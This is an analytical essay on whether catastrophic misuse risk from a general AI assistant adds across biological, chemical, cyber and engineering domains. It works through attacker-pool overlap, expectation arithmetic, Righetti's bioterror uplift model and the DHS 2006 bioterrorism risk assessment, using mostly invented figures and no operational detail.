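# Whether catastrophic misuse risk from a general AI assistant adds up across domains

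## The question, and how misuse risk is assessed one domain at a time

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses "misuse" to mean people deliberately employing AI systems to cause harm, and treats it separately from malfunctions and from the effects of AI's spread through society. The most serious cases involve attacks that could kill very many people. Analysts usually estimate that risk for one kind of attack at a time, with separate estimates for biological weapons and computer intrusion, for example. This approach suits a technology with one dangerous use, but it leaves open whether the separate estimates can simply be added together for a general assistant, meaning an AI model that is available to many people and competent across many fields.

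Someone who wants to kill a large number of strangers could use a general AI assistant to help with a biological attack, a chemical attack, a cyber attack on systems that people depend on, or an engineering project, which here covers explosives, radiological and nuclear devices, and the sabotage of physical systems. Four teams each assess how much danger the assistant adds for one kind of attack. In an invented example, this person would fail at all four without help. With help, their chance of success would be 2 per cent for the biological attack, 3 per cent for the chemical attack, 1 per cent for the cyber attack and 4 per cent for the engineering project. Those figures add up to 10 per cent. But if the person has the money and time for only one attempt, adding the figures counts the same person four times, and their chance of success is at most 4 per cent, whichever method they choose.

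Each kind of attack in the example is a *domain*. *Uplift* is the increase in an attacker's chance of success, or in the harm done, that comes from using the assistant. A *one-at-a-time estimate* is the added risk in one domain if the assistant helped only in that domain, and *the sum* is all of those estimates added together. *The total* is the added risk when the assistant helps in every domain at once and attackers can choose among them. For the person with the laptop, the sum is 10 per cent and the total is at most 4 per cent. Real assessments deal with whole populations, so they also need an *attacker pool*, the people and groups willing to attempt mass harm. How the total compares with the sum depends largely on whether the estimates for the four domains draw on four separate pools or on the same one.

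### What counts as catastrophic

The word "catastrophic" has no settled meaning. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises two American state laws, California's SB-53 and New York's RAISE Act, as calling a risk catastrophic if it could contribute materially to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's safety framework, which *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses as a yardstick, defines "severe harm" as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars lost. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) sets the threshold at something like several million deaths, tens of thousands of times the number in the state laws, or a severe disruption of the global social and political order.

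The choice of bar affects how the risks add up. Righetti points out that someone who wants to kill more than a hundred people could use conventional explosives or a hijacked aircraft, but killing some 300,000 would plausibly require a weapon of mass destruction. At the bar of 50 casualties, then, many attackers already have an *outside option*, the attack they would make without the assistant, and they might choose a method from any of the four domains instead. At a bar of several million deaths, few methods qualify. The sum of the domain risks may then consist of one large term and some small ones, so it would be close to the total risk unless the lesser methods draw attackers away from the worst one.

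### Why a general assistant raises the question

Most dual-use technologies, which have both peaceful and harmful applications, open one main route to harm. A cheaper machine for making DNA could help someone carry out a biological attack but not break into a power company's network. A general assistant opens several routes to the same users at once.

The best-known argument about widely available means of destruction comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The hypothesis is that the urn holds at least one black ball, so that if technology keeps developing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless states become far better at policing individuals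 and at governing the world together. Devastation here means that at least 15 per cent of humanity dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade. In one version of the danger, mass destruction becomes easy for individuals and small groups. This version needs only a few willing people, and Bostrom thinks they exist, because for any action, however self-defeating, some fraction of humanity would choose it. The paper calls people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves the "apocalyptic residual". Disaster follows when the technology gives enough of them the means to act. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but holds that nobody should be at all confident that it is false.

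In Bostrom's simple urn, balls come out one at a time. He also allows for a more realistic urn in which elastic bands tie some of the balls together, so that drawing one pulls out others. A general assistant is close to this second case, because it makes more people capable in biology, chemistry, computing and engineering at once. Whether it also makes more people willing to misuse those capabilities is a separate question, and estimates for a single domain have to take a position on it.

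### How a one-domain estimate works

Analysts estimate misuse risk in much the same way. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) multiply four quantities: the number of actors who carry out a given type of attack, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attack does. They do this calculation with and without AI, and the difference is the risk AI adds. To get the chance that an attempt succeeds, they multiply the chances of success at each necessary stage, because an attack fails if any of those stages fails. A hypothetical attack with three stages that each succeed half the time has a one in eight chance of success.

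Righetti, a researcher at GovAI, a non-profit that studies AI governance, worked through a full example for biology. The scenario is "lone wolf epidemic terrorism": one to five people, acting on nobody's orders, release an engineered virus and start an outbreak that kills more than 10,000. The model has six factors:

- the number of people with the relevant education and enough money;
- the share of them who could do the laboratory work;
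- the share of those who would also get past the practical obstacles, such as detection by the police;
- the share who would want to try in a given year;
- the chance that a release grows into an epidemic;
- the deaths if it does.

Righetti estimated the first four factors separately for three groups: about 150,000 people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 20 million science and engineering graduates, and 200 million others. Righetti compared this with a scenario in which a hypothetical AI system enables an extra 10 per cent of the graduates to do the laboratory work in a controlled trial and helps them produce a plan that expert judges find satisfactory.

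| Righetti's central estimates | Without AI | With the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Biology doctorates who could do the laboratory work | 20% | 40% |
| Science graduates who could do it | 1% | 11% |
| People worldwide able to carry out the attack | 89,000 | 981,000 |
| Science graduates who would try, per million per year | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Chance that a release becomes an epidemic | 20% | 20% |
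| Deaths if it does | 2.5 million | 2.5 million |
| Chance of such an epidemic per year | 0.15% | 1.05% |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 | 14,000 |

The last rows come from simulations over wide ranges, so multiplying the central values by hand only approximates them. The one-at-a-time estimate for this route is therefore about 12,000 expected deaths a year, before any safeguards. Righetti gives a 90 per cent range of roughly 1,200 to 305,000 expected deaths for the world with AI. Six subject experts and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model, and their median figure for that world was 8,000. The possible error from adding domains looks modest compared with that range. If four domains have equal weight, adding all four when only one should count overstates the total by a factor of four. For a rough order of magnitude, the uncertainty in each domain's estimate matters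 more than whether the estimates should be added. But a factor of four may still determine whether a risk lies above or below a fixed line.

The row on willingness to try matters most when adding risks across domains. Applied to all three groups, Righetti's rates imply that two or three people a year worldwide would make the attempt without AI, nearly all of them unsuccessfully, and about five with it. Righetti assumes that the rate doubles among graduates and others, reasoning that more people may try if they know an AI greatly improves their odds. Some of the extra two or three might otherwise have done nothing, but others might have built a bomb, or tried a chemical attack with the same assistant's help. An analyst who used the same method to estimate chemical attacks could reasonably assume a similar doubling, and could easily be counting the same people. The sum of the two estimates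 could then be too high even if each is sound on its own.

Righetti gives some evidence that would-be attackers consider other methods. Many seem unwilling to spend long on biological weapons, plausibly because easier attacks are available, and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo failed several times with biological agents before it turned to the nerve gas sarin. The report's calculations do not include such choices between domains. They cover one narrow biological route. Righetti writes that anthrax and state programmes require separate analysis, and that the same AI capabilities could pose additional risks through chemical weapons, but leaves open how far those risks can be added to the biological one.

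Writers disagree about the size of the pool, partly because they measure different things. Bostrom considers who would use an easy weapon if one were available. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an apocalyptic residual that no punishment would deter, which would mean over 8,000 people alive today. Righetti estimates how many people would put at least a month's work into a hard weapon, with central rates from 0.01 to 0.3 per million per year.

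They also differ on how much a smaller pool of willing people would reduce the risk. In an estimate that multiplies factors together, as Righetti's does, halving that pool halves the expected deaths. Bostrom suggests that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut the risk of devastation from easy weapons by only 5 or 10 per cent, because the number of attackers needed for devastation is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Halving is a change of about 0.3 orders of magnitude, so if the possible numbers are spread evenly over three to six orders, it changes the outcome in only 5 to 10 per cent of cases. Ćirković, in a reply to Bostrom, nevertheless proposes shrinking the residual through deradicalisation. The proportional rule seems the better guide for attacks that each do harm separately, which are the kind the two state laws address. Under that rule, a change in the number of willing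 people would change the estimates for all four domains together.

Assessing domains separately is common well beyond GovAI. Chin maps chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk along one pathway and cyber attack along another. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review that grades AI companies on their safety policies, awards marks for a published risk model in every domain a company has identified. There are good reasons to separate domains, since they involve different experts, different kinds of evidence and even different units. Cyber models usually measure harm in dollars, and biological ones in deaths.

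### Three possible answers

Few writers have explicitly argued for a position on whether catastrophic misuse risk adds up across domains, though several have made modelling choices that favour one answer or another.

The total risk could be roughly the sum of the risks in each domain if different people attacked in different domains, or if an attempt in one domain left an attacker free to make another elsewhere. Anterola and colleagues subtract the expected harm without AI from the expected harm with it for each pathway, then sum the differences over all pathways. They apply this method to cyber attacks, where criminals attack repeatedly and the assumption that an attacker can try again is most plausible. They find the evidence on biology too weak to support a number, so they don't add across the two domains. Doing so would require a common unit. Righetti offers one by valuing a life at about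 $8.75 million, which converts 12,000 expected deaths to roughly $100 billion.

The total risk could also be far less than the sum of the four estimates, if every estimate counts the same few people and each of them can manage only one serious attempt. Murray and colleagues already model this kind of exclusive choice within a single attack. They use a "CHOICE" gate for steps where taking one option rules out the others. For example, an intruder might get stolen data out through the network or through an insider, but using one route makes the other too risky. If the same gate were placed earlier, where an attacker chooses a domain, the four estimates would be alternatives to one another, and the total would depend on which domain attackers chose.

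The total risk could also exceed the sum of the estimates for each domain. *Catastrophic AI misuse*, an overview from the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, comes closest to saying this. It judges that AI-enabled cyber attacks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence on their own, but that they could give a malicious group access to nuclear arsenals or to the information it needs for a bioweapon. A cyber estimate that counts only damage to computers would miss that harm, and so would a biological estimate that assumes an attacker has no help with computing. The number of attackers might also grow. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), which applies the method of Murray and colleagues to cyber attacks, includes people who attempt attacks only because AI encourages them to. A general assistant might encourage people who would not have been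 tempted by help in any single field. Increases in capability and willingness also reinforce each other. In Righetti's model, raising the graduates' laboratory success to 10 per cent leaves expected deaths below 10,000 a year, and raising their willingness to one in a million leaves them below 33,000, but making both changes raises them above 100,000.

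## What it means for risks to add up

"Risk" can refer to more than one quantity, and these quantities do not all add in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the probability of an unwanted event from its expectation value, which is the probability multiplied by a measure of severity, commonly the number of people killed. Righetti's estimate for engineered epidemics includes both. For several domains, an analyst can also calculate the expected number of catastrophes, which is the average count over many possible versions of the same year.

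Expected harm and the expected number of catastrophes always add across domains, however closely the domains are linked. The probability of at least one catastrophe can be lower than the sum of the domains' probabilities, though the gap is usually slight when the risks are small. These rules apply when each domain's risk is estimated on the assumption that the assistant helps in every domain at once. One-at-a-time estimates assume instead that it helps in only the domain being estimated, and most of the disagreement about whether misuse risk adds up comes from that difference.

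### Averages and probabilities

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the assistant helps with everything and that the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1 per cent from biological attacks, 0.5 per cent from chemical attacks and 2 per cent from cyber attacks. Out of 1,000 equally likely versions of a year, ten would contain a biological catastrophe, five a chemical one and twenty a cyber one. That makes 35 catastrophes, or an average of 0.035 a year. The average is the same whether or not the biological and cyber catastrophes fall in the same versions of the year.

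Expected harm works the same way, with each catastrophe weighted by the harm it does. If H₁, H₂ and H₃ are the harms in the three domains, and E stands for the average, then

E(H₁ + H₂ + H₃) = E(H₁) + E(H₂) + E(H₃)

Mathematicians call this the linearity of expectation. It holds even if the domains are not independent, provided the analyst counts each death only once. If a cyber attack closes hospitals during an engineered epidemic and more patients die as a result, the analyst should count those extra deaths under either biological or cyber risk, not both.

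The probability of at least one catastrophe does depend on overlap. If no version of the year contains more than one catastrophe, 35 of the 1,000 versions contain one, and the probability is 3.5 per cent, the sum of the separate probabilities. If the catastrophes overlap as much as they can, all the biological and chemical ones fall within the twenty versions that have a cyber catastrophe, and the probability is 2 per cent. In general, the probability of at least one catastrophe is at least the largest single probability and at most the sum (or 100 per cent, if the sum exceeds that).

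If the risks are independent, the combined risk lies between these limits, and for small risks it is very close to the upper one. The chance of avoiding all three catastrophes is then 0.99 × 0.995 × 0.98, or about 96.53 per cent, which leaves a 3.47 per cent chance of at least one. That is only about one-hundredth smaller than the sum of the three risks, 3.5 per cent.

The gap between the sum of the risks and the chance of at least one catastrophe grows quickly as the risks grow, because it comes mainly from the products of pairs of risks. With risks ten times as large, at 10, 5 and 20 per cent, the sum is 35 per cent, while the chance is 31.6 per cent if the risks are independent. The gap also grows over long periods. At the original annual rates of 1, 0.5 and 2 per cent, the risks sum to 105 per cent over thirty years, which can't be a probability but does correspond to an average of 1.05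 catastrophes. If the years are independent too, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time is about 65 per cent.

An analyst who believes the domains are independent can add their yearly risks if each is a few per cent or less. Heavy overlap makes the sum a larger overestimate, but with four domains the sum is at most four times the probability of a catastrophe in at least one of them. That probability can't be lower than the largest single risk, which is at least a quarter of the sum.

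### Combining risks to humanity's survival

The right measure of combined risk depends on how much harm counts as "catastrophic". At the 50-casualty threshold in the California and New York laws, a second attack is roughly as bad as the first, so expected harm is the natural measure. If a catastrophe would end humanity, it hardly matters whether another would have followed. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) starts from this difference. Humanity survives only if it escapes every such risk, so the quantity to maximise is the product of the chances of surviving each one.

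A small improvement in one chance of survival can raise that product more than a larger improvement in another. In one of their examples, humanity has a 4 per cent chance of surviving one risk and a 40 per cent chance of surviving another. Raising the 4 to 9 makes the chance of surviving both 3.6 per cent, while raising the 40 to 80 makes it only 3.2 per cent. In their first experiment, 783 participants divided an imaginary $100 million among three independent risks. They tended to spread the money too evenly and gave too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive.

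The oddity almost disappears when risks are as small as those usually estimated for misuse. In the invented example above, taking half a percentage point off the cyber risk improves the chance of a year without catastrophe only about 1 per cent more than taking the same amount off the biological risk.

The philosopher Toby Ord addresses the same problem in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about threats to humanity's long-term potential. He expresses each threat as a contribution to one total, the chance of an existential catastrophe of any kind. The EA Forum's *Total existential risk* explains that this common measure depends on assuming that the threats differ in probability but not in severity. The assumption is reasonable for outcomes that all destroy humanity's future. It suits misuse much less well, because one attack might kill fifty people and another several million, so expected harm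 is usually the better total for misuse.

The total risk from two hazards depends on how often they occur together. In Ord's example, risks of 10 and 20 per cent total 30 per cent if they never coincide, 28 per cent if they are independent, and 20 per cent if the smaller occurs only when the larger does. Ord expects most pairs of existential risks to have some positive correlation, because a single development such as a major war could raise many of them at once. The total would then be somewhat lower than the sum of the individual risks.

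How the risks are combined makes little difference to Ord's figures. Ord puts the risk over the next hundred years at about one in ten for unaligned AI and about one in thirty for engineered pandemics. Adding the two gives 13.3 per cent, assuming independence gives 13 per cent, and assuming complete overlap gives 10 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes Ord's warning that the estimates are meant to show only the right order of magnitude.

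*Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, an essay critical of this approach, objects that researchers typically treat such risks as nearly independent and divide them into separate "cause areas", citing Ord's book as an example. The objection has limited force against the arithmetic, because the bounds hold for any degree of dependence, but it is stronger against the earlier step of estimating each risk by itself.

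### What a common cause changes

Engineers who analyse the safety of complex systems look for common causes, single events that knock out several safeguards at once. The tsunami that struck the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in 2011, for example, flooded emergency generators that were supposed to back one another up. *What are the odds?* (2025), a paper on the risk of existential catastrophe from AI, applies the idea to layers of protection. If one layer fails whenever another does, an analyst may count four layers where there are effectively only two. In a hypothetical case where each layer fails one time in ten, four independent layers would all fail together one time in 10,000, but four layers that fail in linked pairs would all fail one time in 100.

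The release of one model could be a common cause of misuse in several domains. Suppose a model with weak safeguards comes out in one year out of ten, catastrophes happen only in those years, and the risks within such a year are independent. The risks in that year must then be 10 per cent for biological attacks, 5 per cent for chemical attacks and 20 per cent for cyberattacks to match the averages in the earlier example. The table compares this case with the simpler ones, again using invented figures.

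| How the three risks are related | Expected catastrophes per year | Chance of at least one | Chance of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never in the same year | 0.035 | 3.5% | 0% |
| Independent | 0.035 | 3.47% | 0.03% |
| All in the one year in ten with a bad release | 0.035 | 3.16% | 0.33% |
| Complete overlap | 0.035 | 2% | 1% |

The common cause doesn't change the average number of catastrophes, and it slightly lowers the chance of having any. But it makes a year with two or more almost ten times as likely as if the risks were independent. This matters to anyone planning for the worst year, such as a health ministry deciding how many emergencies its hospitals should be able to handle at once. It can also matter morally. In *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) work out when more correlation between two risks makes a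 situation more catastrophic, extending a result by Ralph Keeney that assumed independent risks.

Readers who know finance may expect correlation to raise the total, not lower it. O'Reilly's *What Is Diversification?*, a short explanation for risk managers, takes two risks with impacts of 3 and 4. Their combined impact is 7 if they are fully correlated and 5 if they are independent (√(3² + 4²)). In the table, complete overlap gives the lowest chance of at least one catastrophe. The two results are compatible because the table measures how likely a catastrophe is, while O'Reilly's example measures the size of the combined impact. Size matters to a firm's managers because they need enough capital to get through a bad period, which is worse when losses arrive together.

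The financial rule is useful for handling the uncertainty in the estimates themselves. Suppose the estimates for four domains have equal margins of error. If the errors are independent, they will tend to partly cancel, and the margin on the sum will be only twice the margin on each estimate. If the errors all come from the same guess about how many people want to commit mass murder, the estimates will be wrong in the same direction. The margin on the sum will then be four times the margin on each estimate, and adding more domains won't average the error away.

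A common cause also makes evidence from one domain relevant to others. Paté-Cornell, writing about engineering risk analysis, notes that data on one kind of system failure may be relevant to other risks that involve some of the same events. As an example of ignored evidence, Paté-Cornell gives the near misses that preceded BP's 2010 accident in the Gulf of Mexico. By the same reasoning, if someone got past a model's safeguards to plan a chemical attack, people assessing the model's biological risk would have reason to revise their estimates, even if the attack failed.

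### Why a shared pool is a different problem

The argument that a limited attacker pool makes the total smaller than the sum is about the numbers an analyst puts into the calculation, and none of this captures it. An estimate for biology alone may be correct if the assistant helps only with biology but wrong once it helps with everything, because some of the people counted in it will have moved to another method that looks cheaper or more promising.

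Suppose, in another invented case, that ten people a year are willing to attempt mass harm and that each can make one attempt. With the assistant's help, a biological attempt succeeds one time in 1,000, a chemical attempt one time in 2,000 and a cyber attempt one time in 500. Without help, every attempt fails. If the assistant helped only with biology, and all ten people took that route, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.01 a year. The same calculation gives 0.005 for chemistry and 0.02 for cyber. These are the same figures as before, 1, 0.5 and 2 per cent, and they again sum to 0.035.

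If the assistant helps in all three domains and all ten people choose cyber, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.02. If four choose biology, two chemistry and four cyber, the expected number is 0.004 + 0.001 + 0.008 = 0.013, which is lower than the estimate for cyber alone. The bounds in the earlier example do not rule this out, because they apply to the probabilities that hold when the assistant helps in every domain, not to estimates made for one domain at a time.

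If everyone chooses cyber, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 2 per cent, the same as under complete overlap, but the average number of catastrophes is lower. Complete overlap still gives an average of 0.035 a year, bunched into fewer years. When ten people have ten attempts between them and all choose cyber, the average is only 0.02 a year, and the other 0.015 never happen. To tell the two cases apart, an analyst would have to know how many people there are and what they would choose. A better estimate of the correlation between domains would not be enough.

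The *interaction term* measures this difference. It is the total minus the sum:

interaction term = (t₁ + t₂ + … + tₙ) − (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

Here each a is a one-at-a-time estimate of expected harm, and each t is the expected harm the assistant adds in the same domain when it helps in every domain. Risk is *sub-additive* if the term is negative, *super-additive* if it is positive, and additive if it is zero. If we count catastrophes instead of harm, the term is −0.015 when all ten people choose cyber and −0.022 when they split up as above. If the assistant's breadth attracted ten more people and all twenty chose cyber, the expected number of catastrophes would be 0.04 and the term would be +0.005.

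The interaction term is best defined using expected harm or the expected number of catastrophes, as here. If it were defined using the probability of at least one catastrophe, the chance that more than one occurs would make it negative even if nobody changed their plans. Under the expected-value definition, the sum over pathways that Anterola and colleagues use is valid if they measure AI's effect on each pathway with all the others open, but it may not be if each figure comes from a separate study that holds the other pathways fixed.

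Specialists in terrorism had a version of this dispute before general assistants existed. Since the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security has promoted a formula that multiplies the probability of an attack, the probability that it succeeds and the consequences if it does. Analysts had long used such methods for nuclear reactors. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, argue that the methods don't generally apply to terrorists because an attacker, unlike a reactor, can gather information, compare plans and react to the defender's risk estimates.

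In Brown and Cox's main example, an attacker has the resources for plan A or plan B but not both. They use it to ask where a defender should spend money, but it also gives an interaction term. If only one plan is available, the chance of a successful attack is 30 per cent with A and 60 per cent with B, which sum to 90. If both are available and the attacker can learn nothing more, the attacker picks B and the total is 60 per cent.

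The total rises to 72 per cent if the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60 per cent chance that it would, and in the other 40 per cent of cases the attacker turns to A, which succeeds three times in ten. The total is the same if the attacker can investigate both plans fully. If the attacker then prefers A whenever both would work, success comes through A 30 per cent of the time and through B 42 per cent. Those two figures add exactly because one person with one attempt can't succeed both ways. The figure for A is the same as when A is the only plan, but the 60 per cent for B alone is too high when both plans are available.

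In the invented example of the person with four possible attacks, whose chances of success were 2, 3, 1 and 4 per cent, the limit of 4 per cent holds only if that person has to choose a method before learning whether it would work. If the person could check all four beforehand, and their chances were independent, the chance of finding one that worked would be about 9.7 per cent, close to the sum of 10. Real attackers presumably fall in between, because many obstacles appear only during an attempt. Still, an assistant good at judging plans would bring the total closer to the sum, even if each attacker could make only one attempt.

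Attackers' choices can alter success rates as well as the number of attempts. In another hypothetical case from Brown and Cox, type B attacks succeeded more often than type A attacks for both skilled and unskilled attackers. Skilled attackers succeeded 50 per cent of the time with A and 91 per cent with B, while unskilled attackers succeeded 5 per cent of the time with A and 10 per cent with B. Overall, however, A succeeded 46 per cent of the time and B only 11 per cent, because skilled attackers made most of the type A attempts and unskilled attackers made nearly all of the type B attempts. If the skilled attackers who had made 1,000 attempts with A switched to B and kept their success rate with B, they would succeed about 909 times instead of 500. An analyst who used B's overall rate of 11 per cent would expect about 109 successes and wrongly conclude that the switch had reduced the risk.

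## How a limited pool of attackers shrinks the total

An attacker who can make only one attempt may still be counted in the estimates for several domains, so the total risk can be lower than the sum of those estimates. How much lower depends on how many attackers could use more than one kind of method and on how they choose between methods. A small model in which every attacker has exactly one attempt shows the effect of each factor. That assumption fits a plot that ends in death or arrest better than it fits repeated cybercrime.

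### One attempt each

Suppose that 100 identical attackers each pick the available method with the highest expected harm. In this invented case, an attempt with the assistant's help has an expected harm of 3 units in the first domain, 2 in the second and 1 in the third. The outside option, such as an attack with a gun or vehicle, has an expected harm of 1 unit.

Without the assistant, the 100 attackers do 100 units of harm. If the assistant helps only in the first domain, they all move there and do 300 units, so the one-at-a-time estimate is 200. If it helps only in the second, they do 200 units, and the estimate is 100. Help in the third domain alone adds nothing, because an attempt there does no more harm than the outside option. The three estimates sum to 300.

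When the assistant helps in all three domains, every attacker chooses the first. Together they do 300 units of harm, 200 more than they would have done without the assistant. The total is therefore 200, two-thirds of the sum.

In symbols, let N be the number of attackers, hᵢ the expected harm of an attempt in domain i, and k the harm from the outside option. Then

one-at-a-time estimate for domain i = N × max(hᵢ − k, 0)

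total = N × max(h₁ − k, h₂ − k, …, hₙ − k, 0)

If the same attackers are involved in every domain, the total risk is the largest of the risks estimated for each domain on its own. Help in a second domain would be dangerous by itself, but it adds no risk once help in the first is available.

The outside option removes weak methods from the comparison. If a gun or vehicle attack did 2 units of harm instead of 1, the three estimates would be 100, 0 and 0, and their sum would equal the total. An analyst who forgot the outside option would add 300, 200 and 100 to get 600, three times the true total in the original example.

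Righetti's estimate for engineered epidemics subtracts the epidemic deaths expected without AI, but not the deaths from a bomb that the same person might otherwise have set off. Leaving out the bomb deaths hardly matters for an attack that kills more than 10,000 people, but it could make a large difference at the 50-casualty threshold in the California and New York laws.

### When attackers specialise

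Real attackers differ in what they can do and what they are willing to do. A microbiologist may not know how to break into a power company's network, and a skilled hacker may be unwilling to kill anyone. If each person can or will use only one kind of method, nobody is counted in two estimates and the sum is exact.

The table uses the same harms per attempt and the same outside option of 1 unit, but changes what the 100 attackers can do. It omits the third domain, which adds nothing to the total.

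| What the 100 attackers can do (invented figures) | Estimate for first domain | Estimate for second domain | Sum | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All can use either method | 200 | 100 | 300 | 200 |
| 50 can use either, 25 only the first, 25 only the second | 150 | 75 | 225 | 175 |
| 50 can use only the first, 50 only the second | 100 | 50 | 150 | 150 |

In the middle row, 75 people can use the first method and add 2 units each, while the 25 who can use only the second add 1 unit each. The total is 150 + 25 = 175. Summing the two methods separately gives 225, which is 50 units too high because it counts the second method for the 50 people who could use it but will choose the first.

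The same rule works for any number of domains. The double counting for each attacker is the combined uplift from every method that person could use, minus the largest single uplift. Adding this up over all the attackers gives the gap between the sum across domains and the total.

Versatile attackers make the sum less accurate, but they make the total larger. The total is 200 in the first row and 150 in the last, because every versatile attacker can use the most harmful method. Evidence that the domains share one pool of attackers would therefore be a reason to distrust the sum, but it wouldn't by itself be reassuring.

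In the model, if all attackers choose the most harmful method they can use, the total is at least the largest one-at-a-time estimate and at most the sum of the estimates. Where it falls in that range depends on how much the pools overlap. Later evidence on who attempts these attacks helps in judging the overlap, though it comes mostly from people who had no general assistant. An assistant that could teach the microbiologist about computer networks would increase the overlap in what people can do, but it might not change the overlap in what they are willing to do.

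### Why each further option adds less

If an attacker already has several methods to choose from, a new one helps only if it is better than the best of them, and only by the difference. As the list grows, the best method on it can only get better, so the next one has less room to improve on it.

Suppose that attackers have different talents. For each attacker, the expected harm in each domain is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100 units, independently of the other domains, and the outside option does no harm. With one domain available, the average harm per attacker is 50 units. With two it is about 67, because each attacker picks the domain where they expect to do more harm. With three it is 75 and with four it is 80, following the general formula 100 × n/(n + 1) for n domains. The second domain adds about 17 units, the third about 8 and the fourth 5, although each would have added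 50 on its own. Adding up the four domains' separate averages would therefore give 200 units, when the total is 80.

The pattern is much weaker if few people are suited to any given method. Suppose each method suits only one attacker in 100, who would do 100 units of harm with it, and the other 99 would do none. The one-at-a-time estimate is then 1 unit per attacker in each domain, and the four domains sum to 4. If suitability for one method is independent of suitability for the others, about 3.94 per cent of attackers are suited to at least one, so the total is 3.94 units per attacker, almost as much as the sum.

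If the same one attacker in 100 is suited to all four methods, perhaps because that person has unusual patience or money, the total is 1 unit and the sum overstates it by a factor of four. The one-at-a-time estimates are the same in both cases, so four teams could each measure their own domain perfectly and still not know whether the total is 1 or 3.94.

### The 2006 bioterrorism assessment

The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced a similar problem in 2006, when it assessed the risk from 28 biological agents that terrorists might use. A 2008 review by a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, explains the method in detail in its chapter *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*.

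DHS built an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever an attack could go more than one way, with 17 stages. The first stage was how often terrorists would attempt an attack, the second was the type of target and the third was the choice of agent. Later stages covered acquisition, production, transport and detection, including several points at which the authorities might stop the attack. Experts assigned a probability to every branch, including those that represented decisions by the terrorists.

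DHS calculated the probability of each scenario, meaning one complete path through the tree, by multiplying the probabilities along that path. It then multiplied the result by the scenario's expected deaths to get its contribution to the risk. Given the use of a particular agent, a typical scenario had a probability of around one in ten billion and might kill tens of thousands of people.

The full tree was too large to solve at once, so DHS analysed each agent separately. It set the probability of choosing that agent to 1 and the others to 0, then ran 500 simulations of the rest of the tree. One agent's tree had only 1,184 scenarios, while the largest had 192,928. DHS then merged the 28 sets of results, weighting each by the probability that terrorists would select that agent. Three agents together accounted for 80 per cent of the selection probability. DHS did not consider attacks that used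 several agents.

In simplified form, the calculation was

risk = rate of attempts × (s₁h₁ + s₂h₂ + … + s₂₈h₂₈)

where h is the expected harm from an attempt with each agent and s is the share of attempts that use it. The shares add up to 1. This avoids the mistake of counting the same attackers 28 times. Each one-agent analysis assumes that everyone uses that agent, as a one-at-a-time estimate might, but the merging step then divides a single stream of attempts among the agents. The result is a weighted average of the harms, so it can't exceed the harm from the worst agent, and it will usually be lower.

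The tree did allow for repeated attacks at one late stage, but the National Research Council found an error in DHS's formula for the average number of attacks. If each attack had a 90 per cent chance of succeeding, the average should have been ten, but DHS's formula gave 1.25 and a later correction gave 91.

DHS also made the total impossible to recover from its published results. It divided every agent's risk by an undisclosed constant so that the average risks added up to 1. The committee pointed out that these figures would not change if better detection and quarantine cut the expected harm from all agents to a third. Such figures can be used to rank agents, but not to determine how large the biological risk is or how much it would contribute to a total that included other weapons.

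### From biology to other weapons

A 2007 presidential directive required DHS to produce an integrated assessment of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear terrorism by June 2008. The National Research Council advised against using the 2006 method for biology until DHS had corrected the faults. It also advised against extending the method to chemical and radioactive threats, which it considered qualitatively different, but it supported the goal of comparing all terrorist threats on a common scale of consequences.

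DHS issued its first integrated assessment in 2008 and a second in 2011. According to GAO's *National Preparedness* (2011), a report by the US Congress's auditors, DHS combined the results of separate biological, chemical, and radiological and nuclear assessments. The calculations covered millions of hypothetical attacks. DHS planned to update the integrated assessments every four years.

Public slides by the manager of the DHS programme, *WMD Terrorism Risk Assessment in DHS Science & Technology* (Bennett, 2008), outline the method. They describe the chemical assessment as analogous to the biological one. Analysts screened a list of more than 10,000 chemicals down to 60, then used a tree that, like the biological one, began with a frequency of attempts and went on to probabilities of selection. The radiological and nuclear assessment had a similar structure. The slides also include charts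 comparing risk across kinds of weapon, but with made-up data.

These tree diagrams show a starting frequency in each of the three assessments but not how DHS estimated it, which matters most for adding the risks. If DHS estimated each frequency by counting a separate pool of attackers, adding the results counts anyone in two pools twice. If it estimated one overall frequency and divided it among the weapons, it treated the weapons as alternatives, as it did with the 28 agents.

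The *Strategic National Risk Assessment* (2015), a working draft of a federal comparison of national hazards, uses the 2011 integrated assessment for five kinds of attack: nuclear, radiological, biological, chemical, and food contamination. It describes the scope of each and some of the assumptions, but the estimates of likelihood, deaths, injuries and economic losses are classified, as are all judgements about which attacks pose more risk than others. The public figures are minor ones, such as best estimates that 1,800 people would have to leave home for at least two days after a biological attack and 100,000 after a chemical one.

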